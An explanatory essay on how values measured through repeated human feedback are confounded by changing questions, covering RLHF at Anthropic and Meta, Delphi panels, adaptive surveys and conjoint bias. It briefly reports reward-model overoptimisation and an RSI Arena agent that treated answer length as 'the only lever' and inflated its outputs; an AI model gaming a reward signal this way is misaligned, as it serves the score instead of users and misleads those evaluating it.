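# What Repeated Feedback Reveals About Values When the Questions Change Between Rounds

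## What can change when people are asked again?

Repeated elicitation means collecting people's judgments more than once to learn what they prefer or value. Each wave of answers is called a round, and the organisers may revise the questions after it. Expert panels, some surveys, and AI companies that train models on human feedback all collect judgments in rounds. In much of this work, the answers from one round shape the questions in the next. When answers differ between rounds, it is therefore hard to tell whether people changed their minds or answered a different question.

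### Three cases

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chatted with language models. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. For about five weeks the researchers retrained the models roughly weekly on the latest choices and gave the workers the new versions, so workers late in the project compared replies from models that had not existed at the start. Collecting feedback this way is now routine. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical contract for such comparisons runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and developers want the replies to come from their current family of models.

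The Delphi method does something similar with experts. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it as a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" in between. Opinions are anonymous, and the feedback is usually a statistical summary of the group's answers (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). A recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in September 2025. They then saw histograms of the ratings and the reasons people had given, and could revise their ratings in October and again in November. The list of risks stayed the same throughout.

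Other Delphi studies change the list of items between rounds. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked a panel about 18 items on European AI policy, read the answers, and wrote a second questionnaire of 12 items focused on concrete policy options.

In the third case, each new survey question depends on earlier answers. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, estimate how likely people are to choose each product on a long list. Their survey shows a few products at a time and asks which one the respondent prefers. After each answer, a program updates its estimates and selects the products to show next. So far they have tested the method only in computer simulations.

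A stimulus is whatever a respondent sees and has to judge, such as a pair of replies, a risk with its definition, or a short list of products. An adaptive rule is the procedure that picks or writes the next stimuli from earlier answers. Fukuda and Inoue's rule is an explicit calculation that anyone could rerun. In the European policy study, the rule was the judgment of a team of researchers who read the comments. At Anthropic, much of the rule was the training of the AI model, since the retrained model wrote the replies that workers saw next. The workers wrote their own messages, which made up the rest of the stimulus.

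### From choices to scores

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people will probably prefer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe how this process repeats in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A language model writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The adjusted model writes new pairs of responses, people choose again, and the loop repeats. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the Llama models as examples of real systems where this loop has worked.

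Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, rA and rB:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same scale. The formula behind Fukuda and Inoue's survey is similar. Each product has a positive weight, and its chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the products shown. With two products, and with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

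The formula also shows that a single choice reveals little. Lambert points out that the winning response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

### Three sources of a changed answer

Suppose that 88% of annotators choose a cautious reply over a blunt one in the first round (a score gap of 2), but only 73% do in the second (a gap of 1). We can't tell from the percentages alone which of three explanations is right. The annotators' values may have changed, so that they now care less about caution. The retrained model may write better blunt replies, in which case the same people with the same values would choose differently. Or the annotators may have come to understand the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another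 and actionable to a third. An annotator who drifts from one of these meanings to another will change some answers even if the wording and their values stay the same.

Changing the stimulus can shift answers by a very large amount. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* cites a January 2003 survey in which 68% of respondents favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Both figures come from the same survey, so a shift in public opinion over time can't explain the 25-point difference. Answers can also differ when the wording is identical. In December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% if they hadn't. The stimulus therefore has to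 include what comes before the question as well as its wording. For AI feedback, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the annotators' instructions and the interface design as influences on their judgments.

Health researchers have for decades studied changes in how people interpret the same question, which they call "response shift". Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs when a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the observed change in scores. In one of their examples, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 on a scale where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, learns what much worse pain feels like, and rates the same back pain at 3. The question and the back pain are the same, but the patient's idea of a 10 has changed. Vanier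 and colleagues call this recalibration. They also discuss reconceptualisation, in which people redefine the thing they are rating, and reprioritisation, in which they give its parts different weights. For instance, after a car crash that leaves lasting disability, good relationships may come to matter more to a person's quality of life than physical functioning.

Reprioritisation shows that what separates values from readings depends on the purpose of the study. For a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment improved patients' quality of life, the new weights are a problem because they change the score without any change in health. Someone studying values will treat the new weights as the finding, though the recalibrated pain scale is a problem for them as well as for the hospital.

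Any of these changes could help explain a small puzzle in Anthropic's data. When the company's researchers repeated an earlier comparison of some of the same kinds of model, the scores lay closer together. Bai and colleagues thought the main difference was a technical setting that governs how models pick their words, which is a change in the stimuli. They added that the mix of crowdworkers might have changed, or the workers' expectations, because by then the workers had mostly been dealing with better models. A worker used to good replies may judge mediocre ones by a new standard, like the patient after renal colic. The researchers did not separate the effects of these changes.

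A group's values can also change because its members change, even if nobody changes their mind. Of the 19 people who answered the second questionnaire in the European policy study, only 12 had answered the first. Ojanen and colleagues did not observe systematic differences between returning and new respondents, but with 12 returning and seven new, they could have missed quite large ones.

### Separating values from questions

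A little algebra shows what a comparison of two rounds can't settle. Write A(v, q) for the average answer that a group with values v gives to questions q. The first round yields A(v1, q1) and the second yields A(v2, q2). Adding and subtracting A(v2, q1), the average answer that the second-round group would have given to the first-round questions, splits the difference in two:

A(v2, q2) − A(v1, q1) = [A(v2, q1) − A(v1, q1)] + [A(v2, q2) − A(v2, q1)]

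The bracket that holds the questions at q1 is the part due to values, and the bracket that holds values at v2 is the part due to questions. Both contain A(v2, q1), which is never observed in two ordinary rounds.

Suppose 60% of a panel supports a policy in the first round and 70% supports a reworded version in the second. If 60% would still have supported the old version in the second round, the new wording accounts for the whole rise. If 75% would have supported it, changed values raised support by 15 points and the new wording lowered it by 5. If only 50% would have supported it, changed values lowered support by 10 points, but the new wording raised it by 20, so the observed figure still rose. The two observed figures are equally consistent with all three cases. A larger sample can't distinguish them, because it only measures the same two figures more precisely.

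The split could also be calculated using A(v1, q2), the answer that the first-round group would have given to the new questions. This answer is also unobserved, and using it may give a different result. In a hypothetical second round of Pew's two Iraq questions, held after the public had become more sensitive to military losses, support might fall from 68% to 60% on the plain version and from 43% to 25% on the version that mentions casualties. The part due to values would then be 8 points on one question and 18 on the other, and neither figure is more correct. The amount that values changed can therefore be given as a number only for a specified question.

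This formula has no separate term for how people interpret a question. If researchers repeat q1 word for word in the second round, they remove the effect of new wording, but any shift in how people understand the words or use the scale is still counted as a change in values. For example, the back-pain patient would appear to have two points less pain.

Keeping the stimulus fixed is also harder than keeping the wording fixed. Saeri and colleagues repeated the same ratings in all three rounds, so their study comes much closer to observing A(v2, q1) than one with a rewritten questionnaire. But in the later rounds the experts also saw the group's ratings and reasons, and the form already contained their own earlier answers, so what they saw in November was slightly different from what they saw in September. Some designs measure A(v2, q1) more directly, for instance by giving the old questions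 to a random part of the second-round sample.

### Why designers change the questions anyway

Pew Research Center advises anyone who wants to measure change to keep a question's wording identical and the surrounding questions similar. Many survey designers deliberately depart from this, usually for good reasons.

One reason to change the questions is that a fixed question stops being informative. Fukuda and Inoue's program scores each candidate question by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer given everything known so far, minus the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true preferences. Once earlier answers have made the reply to a question about as predictable as it can be, asking it again gains almost nothing. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies related reasoning to one decision-maker.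 Its method keeps every description of the person's preferences that still fits their answers and builds the next pairwise question from that set. A similar problem arises in RLHF because, as training proceeds, the language model writes responses unlike the ones people compared at the start, and the reward model has to score text of a kind it never saw in training. Wolf and colleagues give this as the reason for collecting fresh comparisons on the latest model's output.

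Another reason is that long lists tire people, who then skip questions or answer carelessly. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply a question's information gain by the estimated chance that anyone will answer a question of that length. Delphi organisers usually just cut items. In *CONsensus-based Process evaluation reporting guideline for public HEalth intervention Studies (CONPHES)*, a Delphi study on reporting evaluations of public health programmes, the organisers cut the list from 32 items to 19 after the first round. Panel members found the shorter list more manageable and its scope clearer.

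Questions can also turn out to be flawed or irrelevant. Respondents in the European policy study complained that some ranking items were hard to answer because several options seemed equally important, and the researchers dropped the format. In a 2026 Delphi on custom-made jaw implants, *International multidisciplinary expert consensus on the clinical application of patient-specific subperiosteal implants*, the organisers used the panel's comments to reword ambiguous statements, split those that made two claims and merge those that overlapped. A question that respondents have shown to be confusing should be replaced, but respondents are then answering a different question.

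### Improving a product and measuring values

Whether these changes matter depends on why people are asked again, since a procedure can work well for one purpose and fail for another. Some projects collect judgments to improve a product, such as an AI assistant or a set of guidelines. Others collect them to find out what people value and whether that has changed.

Anthropic's project succeeded as product development. To check that fresh comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal amounts of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies, the other from an even mixture of early and later comparisons, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The experiment does not show whether the workers' values changed during the project, and the researchers did not need to know. They let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.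 They also generally discouraged repetition, which was sensible for gathering varied training data but makes it harder to compare one week with another. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert complains more broadly that the field set out to align models with human preferences but in practice works to make them effective.

Using the same comparisons throughout an RLHF project would make results easier to compare from week to week, but the reward model would learn nothing about the newest responses, which are the ones developers need it to score. Some procedures for measuring preferences also don't measure change. Fukuda and Inoue assume that preferences stay constant while the survey runs, which is reasonable for a snapshot. But if preferences shifted halfway through, the program would combine the old and new answers into a single estimate, and its output would not show the shift.

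In the Delphi study on public health reporting, the panel had agreed on four items before the organisers shortened and simplified the list. After the second round, it had agreed on 17 of 19. This was a success for the organisers, who wanted a guideline that people would use. But the two figures can't be compared to measure how far the experts changed their minds, because the experts were rating different lists.

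## What changes between rounds of human feedback on AI models?

Four things can change between rounds of RLHF: the responses people compare, the prompts those responses answer, the people who compare them, and the instructions those people follow. In published accounts of large projects, developers usually change several of these at once, often on purpose.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues proposed the weekly loop, which they called iterated online RLHF, because their reward model's predictions were less reliable for high-scoring responses. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. A freshly trained assistant would supply such responses, because training had pushed it towards high scores. The loop was therefore meant to change the responses people compared from week to week.

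The comparisons fall into three sets. In the first, workers mostly compared responses from an early assistant that had not gone through RLHF. For the second, a program generated several responses at a time, usually 16, and gave workers the one with the highest reward-model score. The third set used responses from the weekly loop's RLHF models.

The mix of tasks changed along with the models. The first set contains about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The next set has 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 from red teaming, and the weekly set has 22,000 for helpfulness and none from red teaming. Pooling the two tasks would therefore show that workers largely stopped picking harmful replies, only because Anthropic had stopped assigning them that task.

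The workforce changed as well. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and hired more through a second platform. Bai and colleagues thought the workers' quality had probably improved over time. They also suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations, which would have changed the prompts, since the workers wrote them. The choice of judges matters, since in a later check Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of pairs.

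After the weekly rounds, Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, which had learned from all three sets, on held-out comparisons. It predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the weekly set. They concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. Even without a weekly loop, accuracy had fallen when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They gave several reasons, none of which involves a change in anyone's values: judging sophisticated responses may take more skill, the training data contained few of them, and two very good responses tend to have similar scores.

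In a second discrepancy, which is easier to mistake for a change of mind, the models' Elo scores did not match what the reward model predicted, although workers judged that the models improved considerably during training. The researchers calculated the Elo scores from the win rates when workers compared the models directly. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Reward-model scores also predict win rates, so the two scales can be matched. One reward-model point is worth about 174 Elo points, or a win rate of 73%.

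Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the responses having moved away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Another of their experiments shows that such a mismatch can arise without any change in people. They split a fixed set of comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score highly on one of the reward models and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Both reward models were trained on judgments from the same pool, so the disagreement must have come from training the assistant so hard against one of them.

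### Harder prompts and closer responses

Meta's work on its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 is a larger example, in which the annotators, instructions, prompts and responses all changed between the first batch and the last. Annotators made over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta brought in more people and they became faster at the task. They wrote their own prompts, and Meta asked for fairly simple ones at first and more complex ones later. The average example, including the conversation so far, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008, and the average response grew from 159 to 259.

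Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Over the 14 batches, the share of choices they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to its improving models, which increasingly produced two equally good responses.

This matters for any statistic that averages over a batch. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model's accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the preference:

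| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

If the four ratings were equally common in a batch, the reward model's average accuracy would be 66%. If their shares then changed to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest rating to the weakest, the average would drop to 62%, even though the model was just as accurate at every strength of preference.

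For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts more complex after each one, targeting areas where the model was still weak. It also reviewed the annotations and gave annotators feedback on their work, which may have changed how they understood the task. For training, Meta used only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". Anthropic had similarly left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference. Dropping near-ties makes sense for training because they teach a reward model little, but it also removes the clearest sign that the responses are converging. The filtered data could show clear preferences in every round even if annotators were finding more and more pairs nearly tied.

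### The same values with a smaller gap

The Bradley–Terry model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an annotator's tastes correspond to a fixed set of scores. In the first round, a typical pair of responses scores 3 and 1. Several rounds later the model is much better, and a typical pair scores 5.2 and 5.0. The chance of choosing the better response is

first round: 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 88%

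later round: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 55%

Both of the later responses are better than any in the first round, and the annotator's tastes have not changed. Yet a strong preference seems to have become nearly even.

Other common statistics also fall. Two annotators with these scores, choosing independently, would agree on 79% of pairs in the first round and barely more than 50% in the later one. Even a reward model with exactly these scores could predict only 88% of choices in the first round and 55% in the later one. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the annotators had begun to disagree about values, or that the reward model had got worse. Measurement also becomes harder in the later round, where it takes about 400 choices to distinguish 55% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence.

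Real votes show a similar pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%, compared with 21.1% among the closely matched pairs. Because this compares pairs of models rather than periods, it suggests that closeness alone can produce many more ties.

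A choice between two responses also reveals little about how an annotator regards a trait that both responses share. If heavy emoji use lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, so the choice can't show that the annotator dislikes emojis. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) includes a simulation of iterated RLHF, with GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. Later rounds consisted mostly of pairs in which both responses had the bias under study, so those choices revealed little about how the rater regarded it.

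### Four batches from Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. After each release, the team repeated the RLHF loop on newly collected conversations.

Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation from users or internal testers and judged the final responses. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character themselves and judged its responses turn by turn. The team filtered the pairs to limit differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score responses by those features.

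Besides choosing between responses, annotators could answer specific questions about quality. These questions changed because of user feedback, new features and newly discovered faults. Two stayed throughout: whether the response refused a harmless request, and whether it used a stock phrase that recurred across responses or conversations. Their wording stayed constant, but the responses being judged changed, so they were not anchor items, which repeat the whole stimulus.

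Nie and colleagues say they adjusted the annotation guidelines only minimally as the product changed. For example, after version 12 overused emojis, they changed the guidelines and the mix of data for versions 13 to 15.

The team tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons to see how well the judgments carried over between batches. Each row of the table below shows a reward model trained on all data up to the date given. Each cell shows the model's accuracy in per cent, first on static comparisons and then on interactive ones.

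| Reward model's latest training data | 23 Sept 2024 batch | 18 Oct 2024 batch | 18 Nov 2024 batch | 29 Dec 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

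On batches that came after its training data, a reward model's accuracy was roughly 55–60% for static comparisons and 50–55% for interactive ones, where random guessing would score 50%. The September model correctly predicted 72.5% of static choices in its own batch but only 57.2% in the October batch, less than four weeks later. After a model was also trained on a new batch, its accuracy on that batch rose to match the others. Its accuracy on older batches hardly fell, but it didn't greatly improve either. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch contains "relatively distinct preference patterns".

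### Did the preferences change?

That phrase could mean that the annotators' preferences changed, or only that the new pairs required them to make different distinctions. The table gives some evidence for the second meaning.

The December reward model predicted both the old and the new choices with 74.2% accuracy, so a broad reversal of annotators' preferences on similar material is unlikely. Suppose annotators chose playful responses over serious ones 75% of the time in September, and serious over playful ones 75% of the time in December. A model with a single rule for such pairs could reach 75% on one batch only by falling to 25% on the other. The December model could have applied different rules to the two batches, but only if the conversations differed in some recognizable way, such as by involving a new product feature. A smaller change, or one confined to a few kinds of conversation,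 is still possible.

The timing also points towards new stimuli. The September model's static accuracy dropped immediately, to 57.2%, and then stayed about the same, at 55.8% and 57.5%, whereas a gradual drift in values should have made it keep falling. Meta released a new version of the chat model between batches. Version 10, released between the September and October batches, could add a picture to the conversation on its own, so the October annotators were judging a system that behaved differently from the one used in September.

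A reward model can be less accurate on new responses even when the standard of judgment is fixed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes experiments that measured reward models against an unchanging "ground truth" reward. Some were accurate on an existing collection of responses but inaccurate on responses from the model being trained. A shift in annotators' values could not have caused that difference.

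Noise in the judgments affects the accuracy figures, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs. A baseline reward model not trained on these pairs matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, but matched 66.8% of the choices on which all three agreed. After training on the unanimous choices, the model still matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, but its agreement with unanimous choices rose to 70.9%. A batch with noisier labels can therefore show lower accuracy and hide a real improvement. But noise can't explain why static accuracy on the December batch rose from 61.9% to 74.2% once a reward model had trained on that batch, because both figures were measured against the same labels.

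Noise helps explain why new data barely improved predictions on old batches. If annotators' choices are only about 75% predictable, a model that already scores 73% has little room to improve, whether or not the batches reflect the same preferences.

Overfitting could produce the same sharp drop. A reward model that had memorised its training pairs would do well on familiar batches and badly on new ones. Nie and colleagues kept the user conversations for offline evaluation separate from those for training, but they do not say whether this applied to the pairs behind the table. Extensive memorisation seems unlikely, because accuracy on familiar static batches was only 72–75%, and a model that remembered most of the answers would score much higher. The model might still have learned quirks of one batch, such as the stock phrases of a particular version, that did not help it judge the next.

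The interactive results are more puzzling. Accuracy near 50% means that the old reward model was almost no help in predicting which response annotators would prefer in the new pairs. A general reversal of taste would have pushed accuracy below 50%. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations differ more between batches or make the task more complex. Training may also have removed the differences that the old reward model could detect. If the new version had learned to produce what that model scored highly, both responses in a pair would have those qualities, and annotators would have to choose on other grounds. The shrinking gap between responses can't be the whole explanation, because the December model was about equally accurate on all four batches, whereas Anthropic's did worse on later data. Meta's annotators evidently still made fairly predictable choices between the newer responses.

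Changes in the instructions or annotators may also have contributed to the drop. The December batch falls between the release of version 12 in late November and that of version 13 in early January, so some of it may reflect the new guidance on emojis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort the labels, which would look like a change in preferences even if the same person judged every batch. New stimuli seem the most likely main cause of the drop. The table does not show how much the annotators changed, because it includes no fresh human judgments of the old pairs.

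### Reward scores from different prompts

Nie and colleagues also found that reward scores are not comparable across prompts. A common way to find difficult prompts is to pick those whose responses have the lowest average score. When the team tried this, longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and the selection contained four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. The team instead chose prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

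The problem arises because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the reward model could add five points to the score of every response to one prompt, and none to the scores for another, without changing any prediction. Training doesn't determine these additions, so they can end up reflecting the length or type of conversation.

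The average reward can therefore rise or fall between rounds just because the prompts changed. This weakens one piece of evidence from Llama 2. Meta took the fall in reward scores from batch to batch as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. They probably were, since Meta had asked for harder ones, but the average example also nearly doubled in length. If that reward model tended to give long conversations lower scores, as the later one did, part of the fall was due to length rather than difficulty.

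### Keeping one model the same

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting model in autumn 2026. Visitors to a website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. Only NVIDIA Instruct, a version of the same starting model trained by the chip company NVIDIA, took part in both rounds unchanged.

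NVIDIA Instruct's rating, adjusted for length and formatting, fell from 1,094 in the first round to 1,054 in the second, although the model had not changed. Ratings in each round are relative to the average of the models taking part, so an unchanged model's rating falls when its competitors improve. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each model's distance from NVIDIA Instruct. Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind to 35 behind.

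Even when a model stays the same between rounds, the answers people see can change. NVIDIA Instruct's answers had a different typical length in the second round because visitors asked different questions. The agents also had extra time and computing power, so Huang and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

The researchers also estimated how much an answer's style influenced votes in each round. The weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. This is weak evidence of a change in taste. Judging by the published margins of error, each difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could account for it. The researchers also measured differences in style relative to the spread among the answers in each round, so the unit may have changed between rounds.

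The earlier votes had also affected the answers. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes between answers of different lengths. One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its model to write more. The typical answer from the DeepSeek-trained model grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of the longer answers in the second round may have been more complete and others padded, so the weight on length could change even if voters wanted the same things in both rounds.

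## Can the analysis ignore how the questions were chosen?

In RSI Arena, the first round of votes influenced the answers that visitors judged in the second. An analysis of the second-round votes often doesn't need to describe that influence. Under certain conditions, researchers can analyse adaptively chosen questions as if they had fixed them in advance. An adaptive rule that meets these conditions is called ignorable, which means that leaving it out of the analysis doesn't bias the result.

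### Why the rule can drop out

Let θ stand for the tastes that a study is trying to estimate. A respondent answers question q1 with y1, the adaptive rule picks question q2, and the respondent answers with y2. The probability of this whole record is a product of four probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(q1, y1, q2, y2 | θ) = P(q1) × P(y1 | q1, θ) × P(q2 | q1, y1) × P(y2 | q2, θ)

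Each further question adds one selection term and one answer term. For a study of any length, with ∏ meaning "multiply over all questions t",

P(whole record | θ) = ∏ P(yt | qt, θ) × ∏ P(qt | earlier questions and answers)

Only the answer terms, on the left, contain θ. Tastes influence which question comes next only through answers already in the record, and the selection terms are conditional on those answers.

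Read as a function of θ, this probability is the likelihood. A common way to estimate tastes is to look for the θ that makes the likelihood as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-likelihood(θ) = Σ log P(yt | qt, θ) + C

C contains the selection terms. It is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which θ has the highest likelihood. Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior probability for each θ and then rescales, so C cancels.

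For example, suppose one description of a person's tastes gives the two recorded answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and a rival description gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.48 and 0.15, so the first description makes the answers 3.2 times as probable. If the program had a one-in-four chance of picking the second question, both products are divided by four and the ratio is still 3.2.

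*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) shows that this holds even when a program picks questions using its own running estimate of a person's tastes. The program computes that estimate from earlier answers, so anyone with the record could work out what it would ask next without knowing the person's true tastes.

### What the result assumes

The selection terms can be free of θ only if the rule for choosing questions and responses relies on recorded information. Fukuda and Inoue's survey program meets this condition, as did the Anthropic program that picked responses by reward-model score, since the reward model was trained on recorded choices. But Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages, so a worker's interests could influence both the topic and the judgment, and the record captures those interests only in part. Danaf and colleagues give a similar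 example from transport surveys, where it makes little sense to offer car trips to people without a car, yet owning a car already reflects a taste for driving.

The analysis also has to keep the answers that the rule used. If researchers throw away y1, they can no longer treat it as given, and the probability of seeing q2 becomes an average over the answers the person might have given:

P(q2 | θ) = Σ P(y1 | q1, θ) × P(q2 | q1, y1), summed over the possible answers y1

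This expression contains θ, so it doesn't drop out.

Discarding answers based on their content, as Meta did when it dropped near-ties for Llama 3, can bias the results even when no adaptive rule chooses the questions. Suppose annotators choose response A over B 60% of the time, and half of the choices for A are clear but only a quarter of the choices for B are. Keeping only the clear choices out of 100 leaves 30 for A and 10 for B, which raises A's win rate to 75%.

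Finally, the formula for the answers has to be right. The version above assumes that tastes stay constant and that earlier questions don't affect later answers. The second assumption failed in Pew's survey, where asking about President Bush first changed people's answers about their satisfaction with the country. Danaf and colleagues note that analysts can build some of these effects into the formula, for instance by letting the amount of random error change as respondents learn or tire.

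### A dispute over product surveys

Marketing researchers have argued about whether this result can be trusted in practice for conjoint analysis, a type of survey that infers the value of product features from people's choices or ratings. In one popular version, respondents first rate how important each feature is. They then see pairs of products and rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. A program uses its current estimates to pick pairs that the respondent should like about equally, because an answer that is easy to predict adds little information.

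Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, tested this rule on 1,000 simulated respondents with identical tastes. The product was a laptop bag with ten features, including price, whose true values ranged from 10 to 100 points. Each respondent answered 20 questions with random errors that averaged zero, but the estimates were still too high for every feature. The least valuable feature was estimated at 11.8 points instead of 10 (18% too high), and the most valuable at 111.6 instead of 100 (12% too high).

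The uneven errors matter because companies convert points into money by comparing each feature with a price cut. The simulation's estimates overstated the value of the price cut by 18%, more than they overstated most features, so they understated what people would pay for those features. The top feature appeared to be worth $142 instead of its true $150. If it cost $145 to make, a company would wrongly have left it out.

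Hauser and Toubia traced the bias to a winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, errors in earlier answers have often led the program to underestimate the difference within the pair that looks closest to a tie. The next answer then tends to show a larger difference than expected, and the program raises its estimates.

A simplified version of their two-feature proof shows how unbiased answers can produce biased estimates. Suppose everyone values a handle and a pocket at exactly 50 points each. The survey first asks how much more the handle is worth. The correct answer is 0, but half of respondents say 10 and half say −10. For those who said 10, the pocket now looks less valuable than the handle, so bags with and without a pocket seem closer in value than bags with and without a handle. The program therefore asks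 about the pocket, gets the correct answer of 50, and adds 10 to estimate the handle at 60. For the other half, it estimates the handle at 50 and the pocket at 60. Averaged over all respondents, the estimate for each feature is 55 instead of 50.

In further simulations, the average bias was 4.21 points when the program looked for near-ties and 0.11, effectively zero, when it picked questions at random from the same list of candidates. When Hauser and Toubia kept the adaptively chosen questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias vanished. This is strong evidence that the bias came from the link between early errors and later questions.

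The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions before levelling off. Hauser and Toubia warned that this could make people's values falsely appear to change during the survey. A researcher who compared estimates after five questions and after twenty might report that respondents had come to care more about every feature.

The evidence from real people is weaker. It comes from comparing 80 respondents who answered adaptive questions with 88 who answered a fixed set. Estimated values were on average 42% higher in the adaptive group, where the handle was estimated to be worth about $28, compared with $16 in the fixed group. But the groups were made up of different people, some features scored lower in the adaptive group, and the average gap was much larger than the 12–18% that the simulations suggested, so something besides the winner's curse must have contributed.

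Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the analysis can ignore the adaptive rule once the data are in. They gave a simpler version of the argument in an essay for the 2008 conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software, the company that sells the survey program Hauser and Toubia had criticised. Bias is usually defined as the average error over many imaginary repetitions of a survey, but a researcher has only one actual set of answers. They argued that the researcher should learn about tastes only through the likelihood of those answers, and the rule drops out of that likelihood.

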